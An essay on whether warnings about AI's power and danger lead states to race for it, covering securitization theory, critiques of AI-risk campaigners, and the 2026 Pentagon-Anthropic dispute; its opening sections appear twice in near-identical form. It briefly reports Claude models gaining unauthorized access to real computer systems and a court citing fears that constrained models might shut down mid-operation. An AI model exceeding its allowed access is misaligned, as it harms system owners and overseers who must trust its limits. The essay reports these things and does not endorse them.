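# Whether warnings about AI's power push states to race for it

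## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly want governments to restrain it. Some ask for safety rules, some for a treaty, and a few for an outright halt. Their critics, who include people just as worried about AI, think the warnings may have the opposite effect. On this view, a government that hears that a technology could decide who dominates the century will try to build it before anyone else, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The dispute is over whether warnings change what states do, and in which direction.

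The same warning about AI can lead governments to different policies. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic writes that AI "might be one of the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in ...", yet acknowledges that it is building AI itself. A minister who focused on "world-altering" would reason that whoever holds the technology will decide how the world changes, and would fund it at once. A minister who focused on "potentially dangerous" would want inspections and talks with other governments. One who considered the whole sentence might decide that if a dangerous technology is coming anyway, it is better for their own side to have it, which is roughly how Anthropic explains why it exists.

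Real leaders split in much this way in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that the companies would soon have systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", and that the people building them believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reporters then asked President Donald Trump whether human extinction concerned him. He said it did not, according to *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. He was concerned about what would happen if America failed to "win AI", and he put its lead over China at about a year. A week later International Business Times UK ran the headline *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026).

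On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He said nations should therefore agree that humans must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails he wants other governments to accept, including independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents. He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on them when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

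We can't conclude much from these two cases. Trump kept the part of the message about power and dropped the part about danger, but he may have wanted to beat China long before Coxon posted anything. Burnham leads a country with a much smaller chance of coming first, so he gives up less by showing restraint. It helps to consider the parts of the warnings separately.

### Power, danger and the race

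A **power claim** is a statement that AI will give whoever has it very large military, economic or scientific advantages. Coxon's line about hacking anything is an example. A **danger claim** is a statement that AI could cause catastrophe for everyone, including its builders. The best-known example is the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention any advantage from it.

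Few warnings make a danger claim without also implying some power claim, because an AI too weak to interest a general is probably too weak to end civilization. But a strategist can make a power claim alone, describing all the advantages of AI without suggesting that it might act against its owner.

The **race argument** holds that a state must develop AI quickly because a rival will otherwise get there first. Trump's answer to the reporters is a short version of it. The argument depends not only on a power claim but also on the rival being able and willing to build the AI, and on extra speed affecting who gets there first. A danger claim, if the listener believes it, weakens the argument in one respect, because the winner might perish along with the losers. But a listener who thinks a careful developer could manage the danger, and that the rival is careless, can take the same claim as another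 reason to hurry.

Three terms describe what states might be racing towards. **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, so that one system could replace an accountant, a chemist and a programmer. **Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. It would outperform people in physics, persuasion and war planning by as much as chess programs outperform chess champions. A **decisive strategic advantage** is a lead large enough for its holder to gain lasting dominance over all rivals. A state whose AI could disable every other country's nuclear forces would have one.

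The prospect of such a lead is dangerous even if no one ever gets it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that if one country came close to a transformative system, others might be tempted to strike its data centres first.

That temptation is an extreme case of the **security dilemma**, in which steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), this happens because other states cannot tell whether the first is preparing to defend itself or to attack, so they take precautions, and everyone ends up less secure. Suppose a government trains a model to find holes in its own computer networks. The same model can find holes in a neighbour's, and the neighbour, unable to see what the model is for, trains one too. This can happen without anyone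 having issued a warning about AI, which makes it harder to blame the race on those who issue warnings.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The critics' case rests on the idea that words can make a government depart from its usual way of making decisions. The fullest theory of how this happens comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who set it out with Jaap de Wilde in the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They call the process **securitization**, which means presenting an issue to an audience as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. In a later definition by Buzan and Wæver (quoted in Stritzel 2007), a political community comes to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object", where the referent object is the thing to protect.

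A full case of securitization has five parts. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, finds them all in France after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The speaker was President François Hollande. The threat was the Islamic State group, which he described as an army of jihadists. The thing to protect was France and its liberty, and the audience was the French public. The extraordinary measures were border controls and a state of emergency, and heavier air strikes in Syria followed. If the public had refused to go along, Hollande would have made only an attempt, which the theory calls a securitizing move. Alarming speeches about AI may likewise be only attempts, so counting them cannot by itself show that anyone changed course.

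Coxon's post fits the scheme as a move that failed with the most important listener, President Trump. Coxon named a threat (self-improving AI) and something to protect (everybody), and he asked his colleagues to rethink their work. At the same time as he rejected this warning, Trump began a move of his own, in which the threat was falling behind China and the thing to protect was the United States.

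The theory calls it **national securitization** when the thing to protect is the nation, usually from a rival state, and **macrosecuritization** when it is humanity as a whole and the remedy is joint action by states. Burnham's appeal to the G20 is at least an attempt at macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give *Situational Awareness* as a national example. In this 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cast the United States as the threatened defender of the free world and China as the threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. They found that technical organizations mostly spoke of humanity, while government bodies spoke of national security, in terms of either adversaries or risks to manage.

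The humanity framing starts at a disadvantage. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) relate that their school had long expected most securitization to happen between states and similar groups, because such groups readily cast one another as threats and because a speaker struggles to find an audience for anything larger. For example, there is no world parliament to convince. The late political scientist Nathan Sears, whose abstracts appear on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, used the contest between the two framings to explain why states so often fail to act on threats to everyone.

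Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue against equating national framing with racing and human framing with restraint. I think they are right, at least about the examples they give.

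## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Most people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to restrain it. Some ask for safety rules, some for a treaty, and a few for an outright halt. Their critics, who include people just as worried about AI, think the warnings may have the opposite effect. In their view, a government that hears that a technology could decide who dominates the century will try to develop it before anyone else, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The dispute is over whether warnings change what states do, and in which direction.

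The same warning about AI can lead states to different policies. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says that AI "might be one of the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in ...", yet Anthropic is building it. A minister who focused on "world-altering" would reason that whoever holds the technology decides how the world changes, and would fund it at once. One who focused on "potentially dangerous" would want inspections and talks with other governments. A minister who considered the whole sentence might decide that if a dangerous technology is coming anyway, it is better for their own country to have it, which is roughly how Anthropic explains its own decision to build AI.

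Real leaders split in much this way in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He warned in a post that the companies would soon have systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", and that the people building them believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reporters then asked President Donald Trump whether human extinction concerned him, and he said it did not, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), a Bloomberg story. He was concerned about what would happen if America failed to "win AI", and he put its lead over China at about a year. A week later he called the warnings a hoax, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026).

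On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might be nearing the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He concluded that nations should agree that humans must always keep control, rather than race for AI. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails he wants other governments to accept, including independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents. He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

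These two responses are limited evidence of the warnings' effect. Trump accepted the half of the message about power and rejected the half about danger, but he may have wanted to beat China long before Coxon posted anything. Burnham leads a country with a much smaller chance of coming first, so he probably gives up less by showing restraint. Separating the warnings into their parts makes their effect easier to judge.

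### Power, danger and the race

A power claim is a statement that AI will give whoever has it very large military, economic or scientific advantages. Coxon's line about hacking anything is an example. A danger claim is a statement that AI could cause catastrophe for everyone, including its builders. The best-known example is the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories listed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and did not mention any advantage from having AI.

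Few warnings about AI's danger avoid implying that it is also powerful, because an AI too weak to interest a military is probably too weak to end civilization. Claims about AI's power don't have to imply danger, however. A strategist can describe all the advantages of AI without suggesting that it might act against its owner.

The race argument is that a state must develop AI quickly because a rival will otherwise get there first. Trump's answer to the reporters is a short version of it. Besides a power claim, the argument requires that a rival be able and willing to build the AI, and that extra speed affect who gets there first. A danger claim weakens the argument for a listener who believes it, since the winner of the race might perish along with the losers. But a listener who thinks a careful developer could manage the danger, and that the rival is careless, can take the same claim as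 another reason to hurry.

Three terms describe what states might race for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, so one system could do the work of an accountant, a chemist and a programmer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. It would surpass people at physics, persuasion and war planning by as much as chess programs surpass chess champions. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve lasting dominance over all rivals. A state would have one if its AI could disable every other country's nuclear forces.

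The prospect of such a lead is dangerous even if no country gains it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that if one country came close to a transformative system, others might be tempted to strike its data centres first.

That temptation is an extreme case of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that other states cannot tell whether the first is preparing to defend itself or to attack, so they take precautions, and everyone ends up less secure. Suppose a government trains a model to find holes in its own computer networks. The same model can find holes in a neighbour's, and the neighbour, unable to see what the model is for, trains one too. A race can therefore start without anyone warning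 about AI, which weakens the claim that warnings are to blame.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The critics' case assumes that words can move a government out of its ordinary way of deciding things. The best-known theory of how that happens is securitization, which comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Buzan and Wæver set it out with Jaap de Wilde in the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Securitization means presenting an issue to an audience as a threat to survival, so that extraordinary measures seem justified. In a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, a political community comes to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object". The referent object is the thing to protect.

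A full case of securitization has five parts. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, illustrates them with France after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The speaker was President François Hollande. The threat was the Islamic State group, which he described as an army of jihadists. The thing to protect was France and its liberty, and the audience was the French public. The extraordinary measures were border controls and a state of emergency, and heavier air strikes in Syria followed. If the audience had refused to go along, Hollande would have made only what the theory calls a securitizing move. So counting alarming speeches about AI cannot by itself show that anyone changed course.

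Coxon's post fits the scheme as a move. He named a threat (self-improving AI) and something to protect (everybody), and he asked his colleagues to rethink their work. President Trump was not persuaded, and in the same answer he began a move of his own, in which the threat was falling behind China and the thing to protect was the United States.

The theory calls this national securitization when the thing to protect is the nation, usually from a rival state, and macrosecuritization when it is humanity as a whole and the remedy is joint action by states. Burnham's appeal to the G20 is an attempt at macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give *Situational Awareness* as a national example. In this 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cast the United States as the threatened representative of the free world and China as the threat. The essay was one of 25 texts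 they studied from American government, technical and press sources. Most of the technical groups and experts wrote about protecting humanity. Government bodies focused more on the nation, and some wrote of adversaries and emergency while others wrote more mildly of risks to regulate.

The humanity framing starts at a disadvantage. Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* that their school had expected most securitization to happen between states and similar groups, because such groups readily build one another up as threats and because a speaker struggles to find an audience for anything larger (there is no world parliament to convince). The late political scientist Nathan Sears, whose abstracts appear on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, used the contest between the two framings to explain why states so often fail to act on threats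 to everyone.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that whether a government races or shows restraint depends more on whether it fears the technology or its rival than on whether its framing is national or human. A government that cared only for its own citizens might still order developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make people abroad safer too. It might also make companies guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against Chinese theft, which would help keep them from terrorists. This argument about consequences is plausible, but it isn't a finding, because they studied texts rather than decisions.

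*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) raises the opposite worry, that talk of protecting humanity can serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". A state could claim to be racing for AI on behalf of everyone.

### Three ways a warning can matter

Securitization theory describes how a policy becomes acceptable, but it is much less useful for finding out why a government wanted the policy. Rita Floyd argues at length in *Security and the Environment* that the Copenhagen scholars study who securitizes, on what issues and with what effects, but have no theory of the speaker's intentions. To judge whether warnings cause races, one mostly needs to know governments' intentions, and a warning can relate to those in quite different ways.

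A warning can inform a state of something it did not know. The usual example is the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to alert President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. A warning can also reframe a fact, changing how the state sees something it already knew. Officials may know that language models are improving but treat this as a matter of industrial policy until somebody persuades them to class it with nuclear weapons. Or a warning can merely justify a policy, providing a public reason for what the government chose on other grounds, such as jobs or an existing quarrel with a rival.

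Only a warning that informs or reframes can have caused the decision to race, and either kind might instead have changed the target or pace of a race already under way. A warning that merely justifies a decision made for other reasons can still do harm. A legislature that would never pay for an industrial subsidy may pay for a programme presented as necessary for national survival, which can make the programme bigger and harder to stop.

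The easiest way to start telling these possibilities apart is to check dates. Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI in 2019, four years before the Center for AI Safety's statement, so that statement cannot have started the American wish to lead. It is harder to use dates to show that a warning did have an effect. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to speed up the development of AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The recommendation followed years of warnings, but also years of rivalry with China and rapid progress in the technology, so the order of events doesn't show which of them influenced the commissioners.

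Internal records are better evidence, especially those written before officials had to explain themselves in public. If a warning informed a government, the government's private estimates should change soon after the warning arrived. If it reframed the issue, the facts in the files should stay much the same while the vocabulary changes and the issue moves to a different department. A warning that appears in speeches but never in memos was probably a justification. Burnham's case shows how hard this test can be to apply to recent events. He asked the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to publish the letter in which it had briefed him on the risks. The letter is evidence that the institute informed him, but it came out on the afternoon of his appearance, when he needed a public reason, so it may also have served as a justification.

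It also matters whether the people giving warnings spoke to those making the decision. If they didn't, they could have influenced it only indirectly, through the press or staff. Direct contact is weaker evidence of a warning's influence than it seems, because the same person may deliver several messages. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are both building the technology, two days before his announcement. No one could tell from a log of the calls whether danger or opportunity made the stronger impression.

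Comparing a state with others comes closest to an experiment. If a similar state raced without hearing the warning, the warning was not necessary, and if a state heard it but held back, the warning was not enough on its own to produce a race. The comparison depends heavily on how similar the states are, as the contrast between Washington and London has already shown, and very few states are in a position to lead in AI.

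Floyd also checks sincerity by comparing what a government does with what it said it was protecting, and by looking at who benefits. If the two match, she infers that the speaker meant to protect the thing named, but if they don't and the speaker gains funding or a reason to exist, she infers that the speaker acted for that gain. She puts American environmental security policy under President Clinton in the second group because the action never matched the talk of threat. Applied to AI, the check would count against a government that warned of catastrophe and then spent only on building AI faster. The check is not conclusive, because a government may mean what it says but lack the votes to act on it, or may believe that being first is the safest course.

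### Four positions

The disagreement about warnings and races comes down to four positions:

- Warnings sped up the race, because people who told governments how powerful AI would be gave them a reason to want it first.
- Warnings restrain states when they name a danger to everyone, and feed a race when they make the nation the thing to protect and a rival the threat.
- Companies and strategists sold the race to Washington for reasons of profit, influence or conviction, and the people warning of catastrophe had little to do with it.
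- States would race whatever anyone said, because they can see for themselves what AI does and cannot trust their rivals to leave it alone.

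## The case that warnings sped up the race

Critics who think warnings sped up the race usually begin with companies, where they believe the harm has already happened. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that people who feared AI had inspired the laboratories they now oppose, and were about to repeat the mistake with governments. He was writing about two overlapping movements, the Rationalists and the Effective Altruists, whose opponents call them "doomers". The Rationalists gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote essays on clear thinking and the danger of superintelligence. The Effective Altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many concluded that they should help prevent an AI catastrophe.

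Landau-Taylor argues that campaigners who want officials to fear superintelligence must first convince them that it is achievable and supremely powerful. He claims that every time the US government has become convinced of a new technology's importance in the past hundred years, it has driven research on it for military purposes. If so, officials who decide that AI is too dangerous to leave to private companies will take it over and keep building it. He expects military laboratories to employ many of the same researchers, including Rationalists "mouthing platitudes" about safety while they work towards AGI.

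This argument can hold even if superintelligence is distant or impossible, as long as officials believe in it. Landau-Taylor himself sees no good reason to expect it soon.

His starting point is fairly well supported. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who warn of an AI takeover, fictional defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the passage as a summary of fears that many defence intellectuals share. But strategists have worried about disarming first strikes since the early Cold War, so those fears need not have come from people warning about AI.

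### The company precedent

DeepMind, the first of the current AI companies, started in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google. According to Landau-Taylor, its first investor was Peter Thiel, who also donated to Yudkowsky's research institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, the most important Rationalist donor, was another early investor.

OpenAI followed in 2015. Landau-Taylor traces it to Yudkowsky's arguments and, more immediately, to a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, and months later both helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest Effective Altruist funder, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Four years later Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic,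 citing safety ideas that came from the Rationalists. The laboratories also recruited at Effective Altruist conferences.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told much the same story. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind raise money and had played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding, but his account is weaker evidence about DeepMind. His remarks also call for some caution because he may have enjoyed saying this to a man who thought OpenAI might kill everyone.

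The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI support the critics' argument to different degrees. DeepMind's founder already had a company to pitch when he met Thiel, so he got only an introduction and some money from the movement. OpenAI is the better example of a warning that changed a decision, because its founders seem to have taken part of their motive from the warnings. How much either company sped up AI depends on what Google and others would have done without them.

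Landau-Taylor also says that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two or so leading Rationalists, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, why their campaign wouldn't inspire people to build AI faster. As he remembers it, they already knew the objection and agreed it was entirely plausible, and they didn't argue that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

But the race they had in mind in 2013 was between states. They imagined safety researchers rushing to build AGI because a credible foreign project was close behind, as in the Space Race. Instead, American companies competed for profit. Landau-Taylor concedes this but treats it as a detail, saying the prediction was merely "too grandiose". The difference matters more than that, because his claim about governments rests on a precedent in which no government took part.

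Founding a company takes only a few believers and an investor. If a warning makes 999 out of a thousand people more cautious but the last one starts a laboratory, the warning may still have sped up AI. A state programme normally needs a budget and the agreement of several departments, so cautious people have more chances to stop it or attach conditions. People also decide for themselves whether to become entrepreneurs, and those most excited by the claim about AI's power are the most likely to act on it.

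### Would a persuaded government build or stop?

Landau-Taylor names no cases to support his claim about the past hundred years. The Manhattan Project is an obvious example, but "every time" is too strong. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, even though they were known to be dangerous. A government can also fund a technology and restrict it at the same time, as most countries with nuclear power do. The claim is more plausible as a tendency, strongest where officials think that a rival is close and that they can control what they build.

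Members of the two movements who discussed the essay online mostly complained that he had mistaken their aims. He had assumed they wanted to slow AI down so that governments would become wiser. He thought this hopeless, because American institutions are getting worse and a five-year delay could hand AI to a less competent administration. Several readers replied that they wanted the time for technical work on alignment, getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Such work accumulates whoever is in office. This answers his case against delay well, but it does not show that warning a government will produce any delay.

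Another reader answered that most of the policy organizations Landau-Taylor attacked were not seeking a pause, but wanted openness from developers, more safety research, the groundwork for international agreements and slower AI development in China. That last aim somewhat helps Landau-Taylor's case, because campaigners who ask Washington to hold China back have already accepted much of the argument for racing. He had observed that parts of the coalition support export controls to keep the West ahead.

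One commenter thought that government interest could do more for safety than for speed. He put spending on AI safety at about $0.1 billion and spending on making AI more capable at about $200 billion. A government could multiply safety spending many times over, but capability spending already rivalled a big part of the American military budget. Safety research therefore has room to grow, but a defence ministry might not fund it, and one that wanted AI to beat a rival would have an obvious reason to spend its money elsewhere.

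Landau-Taylor also had supporters in these discussions. One reader recalled that the movement had mostly avoided governments until two or three years earlier because it feared military interest. Another said he had preferred to talk to people privately, and was glad that at least he hadn't helped create OpenAI. An Effective Altruist agreed that the movement had set off the arms race it feared, but still favoured slowing down, because smaller accidents would then leave time to correct mistakes.

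### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the American military seemed to give the critics the example of a government that they had been missing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with Claude.

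That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). He thought current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also thought the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

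On 9 January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to include "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts. Another source of friction was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

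Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth would be treating Claude as a danger in one and as essential in the other.

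More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label, which no American company had received before. He barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Late that night, OpenAI took the Pentagon's business. It said it had the same two limits, but it let the Pentagon define what they meant, as jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* recounts.

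Anthropic went to court, with split results so far because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. The majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

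### What the officials wanted

Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter *Tomorrow's Mess*, blamed the quarrel on the people who had warned about AI. He compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched nothing but McDonald's commercials and is then driven past a McDonald's. In extracts quoted in New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), he argues that Rationalists and Effective Altruists spent years insisting that whoever controls AI controls the future. He says they assumed their listeners would respond sensibly and did not allow for officials who were impulsive or acting in bad faith.

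Some evidence supports the claim that warnings sped up the race. Hegseth plainly valued Claude, and officials don't usually threaten a software supplier with emergency powers. His January memo called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. "Alignment" is a term from AI safety research. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, safety researchers' warnings had reached his office in some form, and he had decided that delay was the greater danger.

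Most of what the officials said, however, was about who controls military decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reproduces the posts of 27 February in full. Trump objected to a company wanting to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Neither man mentioned superintelligence, AGI or even China. Hegseth mentioned Effective Altruism only to sneer at its "sanctimonious rhetoric", which would be odd if its followers had taught him what AI was worth.

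Their actions also suggest that they wanted ordinary control over a supplier. Hegseth's contract rule covered every AI company, so he had not designed it to gain control of one world-altering model. The disputed uses were ones the Pentagon might want from existing software. An official who believed that Claude would determine the course of the century would be unlikely to order it out of his systems within six months, or to write, as Trump did, "We don't need it, we don't want it".

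He was exaggerating, since the Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. So officials did want the technology, but on terms that left them in charge, and they thought they could tolerate losing access to get those terms.

People who disagree about almost everything else in the affair also explain it without appealing to a belief in superintelligence. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon, arguing that it cannot depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. Jasmine Sun, writing on jasmi.news, thought that Hegseth was saving face and frightening other companies. Judge Lin likewise found that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic. Sun's account also weakens the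 best argument for Mock's view, that the threats were too extreme for an ordinary contract dispute. She discusses them alongside the administration's pressure on other companies, including the stake of about a tenth that it took in the chipmaker Intel, which shows that this government could be harsh with companies that had nothing to do with superintelligence.

Mock may still be right that years of talk about AI's importance made Hegseth more eager to have it. But Mock offers no evidence that Hegseth heard and believed the warnings, and the Pentagon could more simply have learned what Claude could do by using it.

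### If the models were not oversold

In March 2026, Gary Marcus took up Mock's argument with a different emphasis in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, wants more work on AI safety. He accuses those who said AGI was imminent of hurting their own cause. He argues that their predictions gave AI companies free publicity because the forecasters seemed independent and had influence in Washington. In his view, the predictions made the companies rich and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

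He said the government was grabbing something that didn't work very well. He quoted his own draft from the summer of 2025, which listed the models' failures at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. He was "hard-pressed" to find any field in which they truly acted without human intervention.

Results from 2026 have made this part of his case out of date. Models now do expert work in mathematics and programming, often with little human help. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. People who told governments that such systems were coming may have been early, but the technology they described does work.

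Without the charge of overselling, Marcus can't argue that warnings gave governments a false belief. At most, warnings told them something true before they would have noticed it themselves. That could still matter, because a race that starts three years early leaves three fewer years to prepare. But warnings have less effect as the technology becomes easier to see. In 2015 people had to take superintelligence largely on trust, and those who did were mostly founders and investors. By 2026 the Pentagon had more than a year of direct experience using Claude.

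His worry about unreliable AI in war is more convincing. A model can be very good at mathematics and still misidentify a target, and Amodei made a similar point about autonomous weapons. Greater ability may even make the problem worse, because commanders may be tempted to trust the model with more. This is a reason to fear what governments do with AI, but it does little to explain why they want it.

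His claim that the warnings helped the companies grow remains the strongest, because it fits Landau-Taylor's history. In the same January memo, Hegseth described the military's AI race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If fear of AI helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, it also helped to create the products that the Pentagon was hurrying to adopt, whether or not Hegseth had ever heard of Yudkowsky.

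There is more evidence for this indirect route than for Mock's story about Hegseth's appetite, but how much it sped up the race is uncertain. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had the money and computers to develop it even if OpenAI had never existed. The warnings may therefore have brought the race forward by several years, or by very little.

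## The case that warnings restrain when they name a danger to everyone

Landau-Taylor and Mock blame warnings in general. Other critics think the effect depends on whether the speaker describes a danger to humanity or to the nation. They want the warnings to continue, but without the message that one country must win.

### Sears's ten cases

Most of the historical evidence comes from Nathan Sears, who defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). He asked why states so often fail to find the will and resources to remove threats to humankind, a pattern he called macrosecuritization failure. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Futerman, 2024) quotes his definition. The failure occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue calls it an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do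 too little to reduce or neutralize the danger.

Sears looked at ten cases. Four concerned nuclear weapons: international control of atomic energy, the spread of the bomb to more states, nuclear winter (the fear that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun) and the campaign to prohibit the weapons. Four were environmental: the ozone hole, global warming, the later "climate emergency" and the loss of biodiversity. The other two were biological weapons and AI. By Futerman's account, warnings at least partly succeeded in the cases of the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of the bomb and biological weapons. International control of atomic energy looked promising in the 1940s but then failed.

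Sears attributed the difference to what the great powers did. No world government can act for humanity, so a few powerful states decide together whether anyone does. Considering nuclear war, climate change and AI together, he judged in a separate paper on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)* that only the United States, China and Russia can threaten humanity's existence. A warning therefore has to persuade very few governments, but they have strong reasons to distrust one another.

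Within each state, the story about humanity competes with the story about the nation. Sears named three conditions that favour one or the other: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the domestic groups telling each story have, and what leaders believe about the threats. When the national story wins, leaders put their country's power first because they fear "the Other" more than the danger to everyone.

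This theory implies that people who warn about AI have less influence than Futerman suggests. They can try to change leaders' beliefs and domestic opinion, but they can't do much about the balance of power. If two states are bitter rivals, their leaders will probably talk about the nation and refuse to sign treaties, so the rivalry could be causing both the talk and the lack of agreement.

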